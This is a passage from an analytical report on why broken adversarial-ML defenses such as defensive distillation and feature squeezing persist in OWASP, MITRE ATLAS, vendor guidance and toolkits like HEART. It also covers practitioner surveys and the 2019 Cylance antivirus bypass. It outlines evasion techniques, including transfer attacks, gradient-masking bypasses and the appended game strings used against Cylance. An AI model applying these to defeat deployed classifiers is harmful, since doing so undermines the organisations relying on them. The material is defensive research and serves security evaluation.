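Other copies may be harder to trace because OWASP lets anyone reuse the text without naming the source, so a copy needs no link back to the references or to later corrections. The roadmap also includes making the site easier to find "for training sets and web search". If that works, AI systems will paraphrase OWASP's advice, and whether they include the warnings will partly depend on how prominent the warnings are in the original.

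### An exam based on the AI Exchange

EXIN, a company that certifies IT professionals, has built an AI security qualification on OWASP's guide, the AI Exchange. Van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, designed the courseware. EXIN's sales page *For enterprises and security teams* gives September 2026 as the public launch date and credits the AI Exchange with more than 40 pages of the AI Act's "own security guidance". OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to a draft standard that supports the Act.

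EXIN candidates must read OWASP's *AI Exchange* (2026), a 321-page PDF that OWASP generated on April 21. Its table of contents includes input distortion, evasion-robust models and adversarial-robust distillation. If OWASP corrects these entries on its website, candidates will keep reading the April text until EXIN replaces the file.

The exam itself seems to do little to spread the broken defenses. According to the June preparation guide (EXIN, 2026), candidates must distinguish types of evasion attack by how much the attacker knows. The part of the exam on controls covers governance, sensitive data and limiting the damage from unwanted behavior. None of the listed objectives covers distillation, gradient masking or input distortion, so a candidate could pass without learning that these defenses exist or that they fail.

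One question in EXIN's sample exam should make candidates doubt defensive distillation. It describes a researcher who creates adversarial transactions on a locally trained copy of a bank's fraud detector, then uses them successfully against the real one. Candidates have to recognize this as a transfer attack, the same kind of attack Papernot and his co-authors used to get past defensive distillation in 2016.

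### From ATLAS to Mindgard

The countermeasures in MITRE's ATLAS also circulate as a structured file that security software can load. A copy on a server run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center contains the old wording of the entry on hardening models, which recommends "adversarial training or network distillation".

The file adds a confidence rating that MITRE's text does not contain. It links each countermeasure to the attacks it mitigates, and every link is tagged "almost-certain", including the two for model hardening. The tag comes from a vocabulary based on US intelligence guidelines, where it means a likelihood of 95% to 99%.

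The file uses the same likelihood tag throughout, even for educating developers about secure coding, so the tag is probably a default setting from the conversion. Nobody seems to have estimated the likelihoods individually. A person reading the whole file might notice the repetition, but software that retrieves only the entry on model hardening would find a very confident recommendation.

The copy also lacks a warning that MITRE added later. The copy's one-sentence entry on input transformations advises developers to process all inputs "to nullify or reverse potential adversarial perturbations". In the July 2026 edition, MITRE tells developers to test such methods against attackers who know about them.

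#### Mindgard's advice

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, publishes a library of remedies for its customers. Mindgard's *Model Hardening*, which has no date, repeats ATLAS's recommendation and then extends it:

> This technique strives to make AI models more robust to adversarial inputs

The page names adversarial training and network distillation as the ways to do this. It then gives three examples of hardening: adding random noise during training, gradient masking and feature squeezing. It doesn't warn about any of them or cite any sources.

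Mindgard may have combined the ATLAS and OWASP guides, though without citations this is only a guess. Its term "network distillation" matches the old ATLAS text. OWASP's list of ways to make a model robust includes "randomisation by injecting noise during training", followed immediately by gradient masking, and Mindgard gives the same two examples in the same order and in similar words.

Feature squeezing doesn't fit Mindgard's description of hardening as retraining or redeploying a model with robustness techniques. Xu and colleagues designed it to detect attacks on a model without changing the model, but that explanation wasn't copied along with the name.

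Mindgard's section on how to implement model hardening consists only of the words "Adversarial training, network distillation." Mindgard does not specify which kind of distillation it means.

The older ATLAS text described nullifying or reversing adversarial changes as the purpose of processing inputs. Mindgard presents this as a result, writing that *Input Restoration* "reduces the effectiveness of an attacker by preventing or reversing adversarial perturbations". It adds that the technique introduces randomness, which is true only if the processing is random. Ordinary JPEG compression and median filters give the same output each time for a given input. The implementation instructions are short: "Pre-processing all inference data."

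### A vendor page that warns correctly

Copying doesn't always remove the warning. SentinelOne, a large American cybersecurity company, warns in an explainer on adversarial attacks that attackers who adapt "can neutralize common defensive techniques, like input sanitization and defensive distillation". The page mentions the company's purchase of Prompt Security, so the current text dates from August 2025 or later. Its warning is clearer than anything ENISA, MITRE or OWASP wrote about distillation, even though the page ends with a pitch for SentinelOne's products.

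SentinelOne's main recommendation, adversarial training with a multi-step attack on every training batch, is also sound. It is closer to the real method than ENISA's advice to add some adversarial examples to the training data. SentinelOne notes that this training takes longer and can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it suggests certified methods for the most valuable models.

The rest of the explainer is less reliable. SentinelOne writes that adversarial training "stops evasion attacks before they start", although even the best robust models get about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong. It also recommends running several detectors in parallel because attackers can adapt to a single one. That might help, but He and colleagues found that combining two weak squeezers gave little more protection than the better one alone.

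SentinelOne's estimate that adversarial defenses require 20% to 50% more computation is also hard to reconcile with the advice. An ordinary training update sends a batch of data through the network once forward and once backward. An attack with ten steps adds roughly ten more of these forward and backward passes, so training needs about eleven times as much computation, an increase of 1,000%. The estimate might make sense as a share of the cost of running an entire system, but a team that used it to budget for training would set aside far too little money.

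The explainer has no references for these claims. A reader can't tell from the page that the warning about distillation rests on published experiments.

### Broken defenses in software

A defense is easier to adopt from a software library than from a written recommendation, because a developer can add it with a few lines of code. OWASP recommends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library that IBM started, for measuring model robustness. ART also contains many defenses, including defensive distillation, JPEG compression, total variation minimization, feature squeezing, thermometer encoding and PixelDefend.

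It makes sense for toolkits to include old defenses because researchers need working versions to test new attacks and check published results. The original code is often hard to get, as Carlini and Wagner found with adversarial example detectors.

ART's documentation also handles warnings well for several of these methods, placing them alongside the defense with a link to the evidence. The notes on JPEG compression and total variation minimization warn that defenses have limitations and link to the paper by Athalye and colleagues that broke both. The notes on feature squeezing link to *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*.

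#### HEART's tutorial

HEART extends ART for people who test AI systems and is designed to work with the US Defense Department's testing tools. Its tutorial *How to Create Defenses* imports JPEG compression, total variation minimization, a detector and defensive distillation from ART. The tutorial omits ART's specific warnings but includes a general note near the top that a model with defenses "may still be successfully attacked!"

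The tutorial rightly calls adversarial training the gold standard, but its experiments give a different impression. They use only twelve satellite images, so one image can shift a score by 8.3 percentage points. The main attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.03, about the usual limit of 8/255.

| Defense | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Model used to create the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
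| None | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | The same model |
| Adversarial training, old attack | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | The model before training |
| Adversarial training, new attack | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | The trained model |
| JPEG compression | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | A model without compression |
| Total variation minimization | Not measured separately | 8 of 12 | A model without the defense |
| Defensive distillation | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | A model without distillation |

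Adversarial training is the only defense in the table that was tested against a new attack designed for the defended model, and its apparent benefit disappeared. The others were tested on adversarial examples made for a model without the defense. A beginner who compares the results would conclude that JPEG compression and total variation minimization work better than adversarial training, the gold standard.

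The tutorial could have tested JPEG compression properly by changing the code slightly to run the attack on the defended model. ART already supports this, and by default it uses BPDA for preprocessing steps that have no usable gradient.

With total variation minimization, the model classified eight of the twelve images correctly under the white-box attack but only six under a black-box attack. This should have raised suspicion, because Athalye and colleagues listed a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one among their warning signs in 2018. With so few images the difference could be chance, and neither attack took the defense into account. But the tutorial doesn't mention the problem, and presents the comparison as an illustration that different attacks can give different results.

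The detector's results are even less informative. The tutorial trains it on the twelve original images and twelve altered ones, then tests it on the same 24. It classifies all 24 correctly, but it catches three out of twelve images altered by a different attack.

#### Distillation without a temperature

The HEART tutorial describes defensive distillation as a way to defend against white-box attacks "(or mask the gradients)", and says it makes white-box adversarial examples harder to create. Masking the gradients is the reason the defense fails, but the tutorial presents it as how the defense works. It doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner.

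According to the explanation, the method changes a temperature parameter, but the code never sets one. The code adds an ordinary softmax, which has a temperature of 1, and passes the first network's probabilities to the second. This is plain distillation between two networks of the same design, without the raised temperature that made gradients vanish in the original defense.

The test has other problems. It attacks the distilled model with five steps and the undefended model with ten, and the two models' results differ by one image. The tutorial then reports a black-box result for the "defended" model, but the code runs the undefended one.

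The training steps may not have worked either. For both adversarial training and distillation, the code sets up the optimizer, which adjusts a network's parameters, for one copy of the network and then trains another, so the optimizer would have no effect on the copy being tested. That would explain why adversarial training gave no benefit against a new attack, although training on twelve images would be a poor test in any case.

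These look like ordinary mistakes in a short tutorial. Some of the text is left over from another one, since the introduction describes a different attack and a different set of images. HEART also encourages users to change the settings and rerun the tests. But the stated goal for JPEG compression is higher robust accuracy than before, and a user can achieve that by tuning the defense against an attack that doesn't account for it.

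### How this compares with citations of discredited papers

Researchers have measured a similar problem in biomedicine. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Citing authors wrote about the papers in much the same way before and after the retractions.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more on average than those that replicated, and the gap remained after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure.

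Six of the guides, vendor pages and tutorials discussed so far present or discuss distillation as a defense: those from ENISA, MITRE, OWASP, Mindgard, SentinelOne and HEART. Two of them, OWASP and SentinelOne, warn specifically about its effectiveness. That is a higher share than in either study, but six documents chosen for their relevance can't give a reliable rate. The studies also counted all citations, including passing mentions, whereas most of these documents recommend distillation to people who might use it.

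Broken defenses also differ from retracted papers in how their failure becomes known. Journals usually retract papers for misconduct or serious errors. Papernot and colleagues reported their results honestly, and the attack they tested did fail almost every time. They drew the wrong conclusion about other attacks, which is not normally a reason for retraction, so their paper carries no notice for databases to flag.

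A failed replication is a closer comparison, since the original paper also stays in the literature without a notice. But a failed replication can leave doubt about who is right, because the second study may have used different participants or drawn an unusual sample by chance. Carlini and Wagner's attacks leave less doubt, because they succeeded on every image they tried and anyone with a distilled network can rerun them.

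## Why practitioners and vendors seldom drop a broken defense

Advice to use broken defenses spreads through copying, but organizations could still reject it. They may keep a broken defense because they do not know it has failed, never see it fail, gain nothing by replacing it, or think replacing it is someone else's job. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners about several of these reasons since at least 2020. None of their studies appears to have asked whether anyone uses a refuted defense or has dropped one, so applying their findings to broken defenses requires inference.

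### What practitioners know

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations, usually speaking to a model developer and someone in charge of security. Most of the organizations were large, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, health care and cybersecurity. Even so, only five reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 lacked the right ones and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its findings.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

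An organization that wants guidance but has little knowledge will probably trust a list of defenses, and it may trust software even more. Many of the security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already withstood adversarial testing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this assumption came from the analysts' experience with ordinary software, where they expect large companies to test the libraries they release. Someone with that expectation could easily mistake the inclusion of defensive distillation in a toolkit for an endorsement.

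Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. They recruited participants on a freelancing site without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Three had come across it in university courses and could name a threat, but none of them could describe a defense concretely. Several participants found research papers hard to follow or apply, and one guessed that only a tenth of the practitioners they knew could read them. Many said they would look for a ready-made defense in a software library.

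This puts refutations, which appear in research papers, at a disadvantage to the ready-made defenses in toolkits.

However, this kind of ignorance mostly explains why companies have no defense. Of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study, 20 had never implemented one and so had none to drop.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) bears more directly on misplaced confidence. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Nine believed that techniques they had in place worked as defenses, but the researchers did not test this. The techniques described were mostly general ones, such as retraining a model or having a person check its data, and some companies used them for reasons other than defense. Participants also confused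 attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One argued that an evasion attack would require knowing "which keys we use", although an attacker who can submit inputs needs no keys.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners how relevant various attacks were, including an invented one in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. The sample was probably better informed than average, since the researchers recruited partly in an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

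More recent work gives little sign of improvement. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that research results often don't reach practitioners, and that even practitioners who know about the attacks struggle to evaluate their own models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran six such tests on 12 people, and the results for security (p = 0.017 and 0.035) would not remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

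In the same paper's review of defenses, Kakkad and colleagues list several methods, including feature squeezing, and call them all "proven effective". He et al. had broken the individual squeezers nine years earlier. If researchers who write about security education can miss that result, a busy engineer certainly can.

These studies used different methods and samples, and together they are good evidence that most practitioners know little about attacks on models. But nobody has compared better-informed practitioners with the rest to see whether they drop broken defenses more often.

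### Why failures go unnoticed

Developers usually find out that software is broken when something goes wrong. A broken defense causes trouble only if someone attacks the model in a way the defense should have stopped, which seems uncommon. Even then, the developers learn of it only if they can tell the attack from an ordinary model error, which also seems uncommon.

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of participants said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Many of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems, such as data breaches. Only five described an attack on a model, and three of those were evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted anyone had caused them on purpose. None of the three descriptions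 mentions an attack that used gradients.

A later survey suggests that one reason is the limited access practitioners give outsiders. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% gave outsiders what a white-box evasion attack needs, which is access to the model and a way to submit inputs. Without the requirement for model access, the share rose to 34.6%. About 15% of all participants allowed some queries but fewer than 100, too few for most of the published black-box attacks the researchers reviewed, and roughly as many set no limit.

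These figures may understate the danger, because practitioners reported them and left out any access they didn't know about, and because a transfer attack needs only a single submission. Still, the figures make it plausible that few companies have faced the kind of attack that broke defensive distillation.

Companies that do face an attack may not notice it. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked about noticing attacks, with answers on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. The participants may have had no basis for an estimate, although a badly worded question could have produced the same curve. In the 2022 survey, six people who thought evasion mattered did not consider it a security issue, and one suggested it might be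 overfitting. A company that thinks this way could record a successful attack as an ordinary error and retrain the model.

A made-up example shows how little a company learns from a quiet year. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone carries out an attack that would beat a broken defense, and a 10% chance that the company would notice. A broken defense then leads to a noticed failure in only 2% of years. If the company starts out thinking the defense is equally likely to work or to be broken, the probability that it works after one year without an incident is

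1 ÷ (1 + 0.98) = 50.5%

After ten years without an incident, the probability that the defense works is still only 55%. Suppose the company instead hires someone whose adaptive attack would beat a broken defense nine times out of ten. If that attack fails, the probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 91%, after one test.

Few companies run such a test. Only one of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had checked a model for adversarial weaknesses before release. A company that tests with old attacks may become more confident in a broken defense, because distillation stops the original version of JSMA almost every time.

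Grosse and colleagues found in 2022 that organizations with more exposure to attacks, or a higher expectation of them, had more mitigations, as one would expect if experience of attacks improves defenses. But the mitigations they counted included documentation and incident response plans, so the result doesn't show that attacked companies choose better technical defenses. The cause could also run the other way, because a company with more safeguards may notice more attacks.

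The surveys show that practitioners rarely report evasion attacks. The inference that this keeps broken defenses in place is fairly strong, because the arithmetic gives a similar result for any low rate of noticed attacks.

### The Cylance bypass

In 2019 a vendor did get clear feedback about a weakness in its model. Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used machine learning to recognize malware. On July 18 Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, published a way to get past it. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers had noticed that the software seemed to give special treatment to files associated with a certain video game. When they added strings from the game to the end of 384 known malicious files, more than 83% got past the software, including well-known hacking tools and banking malware.

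It was a very simple evasion attack, with no limit on how much it could change the file. Skylight called it a universal bypass and had not warned Cylance in advance. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, asked how much credibility the firm had lost through the publicity.

Within three days, Cylance confirmed the problem and promised customers an automatic fix (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019). On July 21 it added that the bypass was not universal and got past only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Jonathan Spring wrote a public note on the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks software vulnerabilities. The note includes Cylance's statement that it had "fully remediated" the problem. In early August the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, directed users to the note in an alert, *Cylance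 Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

Cylance's statement doesn't prove that its model became robust, because a fix that stops one set of strings may not stop another. But the company had to investigate, take a position and change its product in public.

Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, was a training method rather than a product, so no customer could ask for a patch and no company had to disclose whether it used the method. Only the method's inventors had to respond, and they did, but they were not responsible for anyone's deployed system. The same was true when researchers broke thirteen defenses in 2020. Nearly all the designers accepted the results, but this did not alert any company that might have copied their ideas.

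One case can't establish that Cylance acted because its product was named. Cylance sold security software, so a bypass meant the product failed at what customers bought it to do, and the press covered the story. A retailer with a similar flaw in its recommendation system might have ignored it.

### Buyers who cannot test robustness

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, used-car buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a price that reflects the average quality. The owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and drives the price down further. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, later applied the idea to security products. If customers can't tell which product is more secure, they have no reason to pay more for it.

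In a hypothetical market for fraud detectors, half the products have been through adversarial training and the other half rely on a broken defense.

| | Robust detector | Detector with a broken defense |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the vendor | $70,000 | $10,000 |

A buyer who can't tell which detectors are robust will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price, a vendor loses $10,000 on every robust detector and stops selling them. Once buyers realize that no robust detectors are left, the price falls to $20,000, and vendors of the other kind still make a profit of $10,000 on each sale. Nobody sells the robust detector, although it is worth $30,000 more than it costs to make. It would survive only if at least 62.5% of the products on offer were robust, because the average value would then cover the $70,000 it costs to make.

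A reliable test would solve the problem if it cost less than that $30,000, because the buyer could pay for it and both sides would still gain from the sale. But testing robustness requires an expert to design an attack for the particular defense, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that nobody can automate that design work. Each new buyer also has to pay for the test again unless someone publishes the result.

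Buyers can easily test accuracy on ordinary inputs, but this test favors the broken defense. Adversarial training usually lowers that accuracy, while defensive distillation barely changes it. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money. About two thirds of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues thought that security measures would affect accuracy more than anything else. A buyer who compares an adversarially trained detector with a distilled one would see the first detector's lower accuracy but not its greater robustness.

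Broken defenses could stay on the market even if every vendor is honest. In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers know which cars are lemons, but a vendor that uses a broken defense may sincerely believe it works. Buyers still can't reward the better product, because they can't tell which one it is.

There is some evidence that buyers lack the information they need. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, a 2025 interview study with 15 participants, some said they could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no assurance about their own vendors' security. But nobody seems to have measured whether this has led customers to pay less for robust models or vendors to stop offering them. SentinelOne's page also shows that a vendor may warn customers about weak defenses while selling its own products. The lemons model is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for vendors'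 behavior.

### The checklist effect

Many organizations manage security by working through a list of controls. An auditor or client may ask why a control is missing, but probably nobody will ask why a useless one is included. The person filling in the list therefore takes less risk by including a useless control than by omitting it, especially if, like defensive distillation, it is cheap.

There is very little evidence that this happens with machine learning defenses. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study had taken certifications "to convince the big clients" that the company cared about data privacy. Another, asked about responsibility for security, answered, "I just follow the protocols". People with these attitudes would probably implement a broken defense if a certification or protocol required it. But no participant had learned about attacks on models from a certification course,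 and Mink and colleagues knew of no certification that covered such attacks. EXIN has since created one, but its listed exam objectives don't include distillation.

Formal rules are also not always so one-sided. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, requires organizations to justify the controls they include as well as any on the standard's own list that they leave out. In practice, though, organizations can easily justify a control that an official guide recommends. For example, a company could justify including defensive distillation by citing ENISA's guidance.

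Audits can also go out of date. A participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* objected to using ISO/IEC 27001 for AI because it assesses a system at a single point in time. An auditor in June 2016 could reasonably have accepted defensive distillation, which had just appeared at a leading security conference. By August the same judgment would have been wrong, even if the company's system had not changed.

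### Who is responsible for removing a defense

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, argue that companies need to decide which staff should protect their models, because attacks can enter at several points and defending each one requires different skills. For example, an attacker might put a sticker on a road sign or camera lens, alter data on its way to the model, break into the server, or plant a hidden flaw in the model before the company installs it. Gupta and Dasgupta assign these points of attack to different jobs and treat adaptive attacks separately.

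| Point of attack | Suggested defense | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Preprocessing | System and software developers |
| Sensor or other device | Testing and reliability | Operations engineers |
| Communication channel | Network defenses and cryptography | Network and IT security staff |
| Operating system | Intrusion detection and access control | Network and IT security staff |
| Model structure | Formal methods | Data and machine learning scientists |
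| Adaptive attack | Models that keep learning and changing | Data and machine learning scientists, network staff |

Gupta and Dasgupta reason that an attacker who already controls the server or the channel has little need for adversarial examples, since changing the model's answer directly is easier. Ordinary security staff should therefore protect the server and the channel. Data scientists are responsible for training methods, and developers can add preprocessing while the system is running. Gupta and Dasgupta conclude that all these groups must work together, although they don't yet consider adversarial examples a serious enough threat to need much beyond standard security.

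The division makes sense, but the paper illustrates how a broken defense can persist under it. Gupta and Dasgupta list distillation among the major defenses and then call it out of date, citing Carlini and Wagner. Two sections later, when they assign defenses to job roles, they give distillation to data scientists without repeating the warning. They make developers responsible for preprocessing, although Athalye and colleagues had broken many such methods by 2018. They note that preprocessing doesn't change as attacks improve.

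In their abstract, Gupta and Dasgupta call for clarity about who should implement defenses, validate them and justify the need for them. The table covers only who implements each defense. It assigns nobody to check years later whether a defense has been refuted, so a company that followed it could still be unaware of a refutation.

Gupta and Dasgupta present no data on how companies behave, but the interviews support part of their argument. Four of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants placed responsibility for attacks on models with others, such as clients or another team. One respondent told Kumar and colleagues that the company used a cloud machine learning service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Ten of the 28 organizations in that study built their systems with such services. Only one of Mink and colleagues' participants reported having a dedicated team for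 these attacks. Others assigned responsibility to security staff, web developers or the company's owner, and one described the security team as living in a different world.

Unclear responsibility probably matters even more for removing a defense than for adding one. A team can add a defense during a project and move on, but someone has to keep following the research afterward to know when to remove it. Removing distillation also means training, testing and releasing a new model, which is hard to justify if the old one seems to work. The interviews show that responsibility is often unclear, but they don't include a case in which this kept a broken defense in place.

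### Comparing these causes with the known cases

The guides provide a rough check on these explanations, because their editors also kept or added broken defenses. Lack of knowledge fits MITRE's case best. Its editors rewrote the entry on hardening models and changed "network distillation" to "defensive distillation", so they had not simply neglected the page. They would probably not have made that change if they had known about the refutation.

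OWASP's contributors cite Carlini and Wagner's paper directly after the method it broke, so ignorance of the refutation doesn't explain why the method is still in their guide. Unclear responsibility seems more likely, since many volunteers edit the guide and removing an entry means overruling whoever wrote it. ENISA's catalogue includes the refutation in its bibliography, but the people who compiled the catalogue may have read that paper only as a description of an attack.

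The lemons model explains little about these three organizations because none of them sells a defense. Missing feedback could explain all three cases. No company appears to have publicly blamed an attack on the organizations' advice about distillation, so their editors have not had to answer a complaint like the one Cylance faced.

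## The argument for keeping a broken defense as one layer among several

An organization may have a reason to keep a defense it knows is broken. Breaking a defense usually takes an attack designed for it, and most attackers may never design one. A cheap filter that stops those attackers could then be worth having, as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

### Evidence that attackers keep things simple

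*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for this argument. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then looked at three cases from industry.

A cybersecurity company shared data from its detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple, decades-old tricks and no sign that anyone had used gradients.

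This sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it could easily have missed a successful gradient attack, which might have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

A 2021 contest asked teams to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because they leave out people's time.

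The remaining case, Facebook's spam detector, has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, so few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers have to get past all four layers, and they get little feedback because the system delays its response and bases it on several layers.

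Many attackers also have little access. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5% of practitioners said outsiders could not query their model. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range needed for most of the black-box attacks the researchers reviewed.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenses have value even if they work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organization TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues similarly argue that perfect defense is impossible, so defenders should work out whom they expect to face and make attacks difficult enough to deter them. They don't recommend defensive distillation, however, and use it as an example of a defense that looked good only because its inventors had tested it too narrowly. They advise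 checking any defense before using it and periodically afterward.

### Defenses against attacks that few people use

A defense that only stops gradient attacks is of little use if real attackers don't compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that in network intrusion detection, most defenses against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit, because the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

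Defensive distillation only hides the network's mistakes from gradient attacks, so there is no reason to expect it to stop an attacker who finds them by guessing.

Attackers who compute gradients can beat distillation without adapting anything, because Carlini and Wagner's three attacks from 2016 use the logits and work on a distilled network unchanged. Distillation therefore helps mainly against attackers who can compute gradients but choose an outdated or very basic attack. Carlini and Wagner also found that a stronger attack was often enough to weaken detectors.

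The argument for layers is stronger when a filter stops methods that ordinary attackers use. An organization would have to test the filter against those methods, because stopping a gradient attack from a research paper doesn't show that the filter would stop them.

### When layers multiply protection

Suppose two filters each stop 90% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

share past the first × share of those that also get past the second

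If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that beats the first filter also beats the second, 0.1 × 1 = 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attacks.

| Situation | Past the first filter | Past both | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters fail independently | 100 | 10 | 99% |
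| The same attacks beat both filters | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Every attacker adapts to both filters and succeeds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Real attackers are probably a mixture. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks come from people who adapt and always succeed, and each filter independently misses 10% of the other 950. One filter then lets through 145 attacks, two let through about 60, and three let through about 51. The second filter is well worth having in this example, even though it does nothing against the attackers who adapt. The third prevents only about nine more attacks, because nearly all the remaining ones come from attackers who adapt.

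Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker needs ten attempts on average. If a second filter lowers that chance to 1%, the average rises to 100. With a limit of one query a minute, the second filter raises the average time from ten minutes to an hour and 40 minutes. Without a limit, a program could make all 100 attempts in seconds. A weak filter therefore slows attackers more when another layer limits how often they can try.

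### What happened when researchers combined weak defenses

Warren He and colleagues tested whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. An attacker who knew about every component got past all three combinations they tried.

The first system was feature squeezing with both its squeezers. The second combined one general network with several "specialist" networks, each trained on a subset of the classes, and treated an image as suspicious when the networks disagreed. The third combined three detectors from different research groups and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The table shows the average total length of the change needed to fool each system.

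| Combination | Dataset | Compared with | Change needed for the comparison | Change needed for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squeezers | MNIST | Color reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Two squeezers | CIFAR-10 | Color reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and a general network | MNIST | One ordinary network | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | No detector | 0.11 | 0.18 |

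The combinations made some attacks harder. Using the three detectors together raised the change needed to fool the system by about 60%, but He and colleagues judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals. On CIFAR-10, fooling the two squeezers together took a smaller change than fooling color reduction alone. Adding a check shouldn't make a system easier to fool, so the attack on the combination was probably better at finding small changes.

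He et al. also tested how often adversarial examples made to beat one of the three detectors beat the others. One detector examines the image, one examines the network's inner layers, and one checks whether the network's final layer responds as it does to natural images.

| Examples made to beat | Also beat the image detector | Also beat the inner-layer detector | Also beat the final-layer detector |
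|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adding the final-layer detector to the image detector would stop only 4% of the attacks designed to beat the image detector. The image detector, by contrast, would stop 79% of the attacks designed to beat the final-layer detector. Layers can therefore help against an attacker who knows about only one of them, but how much they help depends on the pair. An organization can't predict the benefit from each detector's own success rate.

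These results cover three combinations of early defenses, so they don't show that every combination fails. *ATHENA* (2020), by contrast, argues that many different image transformations can make up for each other's weaknesses, though it accepts that two or three rarely work against every kind of attack. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. This could plausibly work against attackers who don't know about the system, but an informed attacker can still target all the classifiers at once. The ensembles that MITRE recommends in ATLAS have the same problem.

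### What a weak layer costs

A defense that makes a model less accurate can do more harm than the attacks it prevents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate where the two balance. If an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, and the defense stops every attack, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

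accuracy without the defense × share of inputs that are attacks

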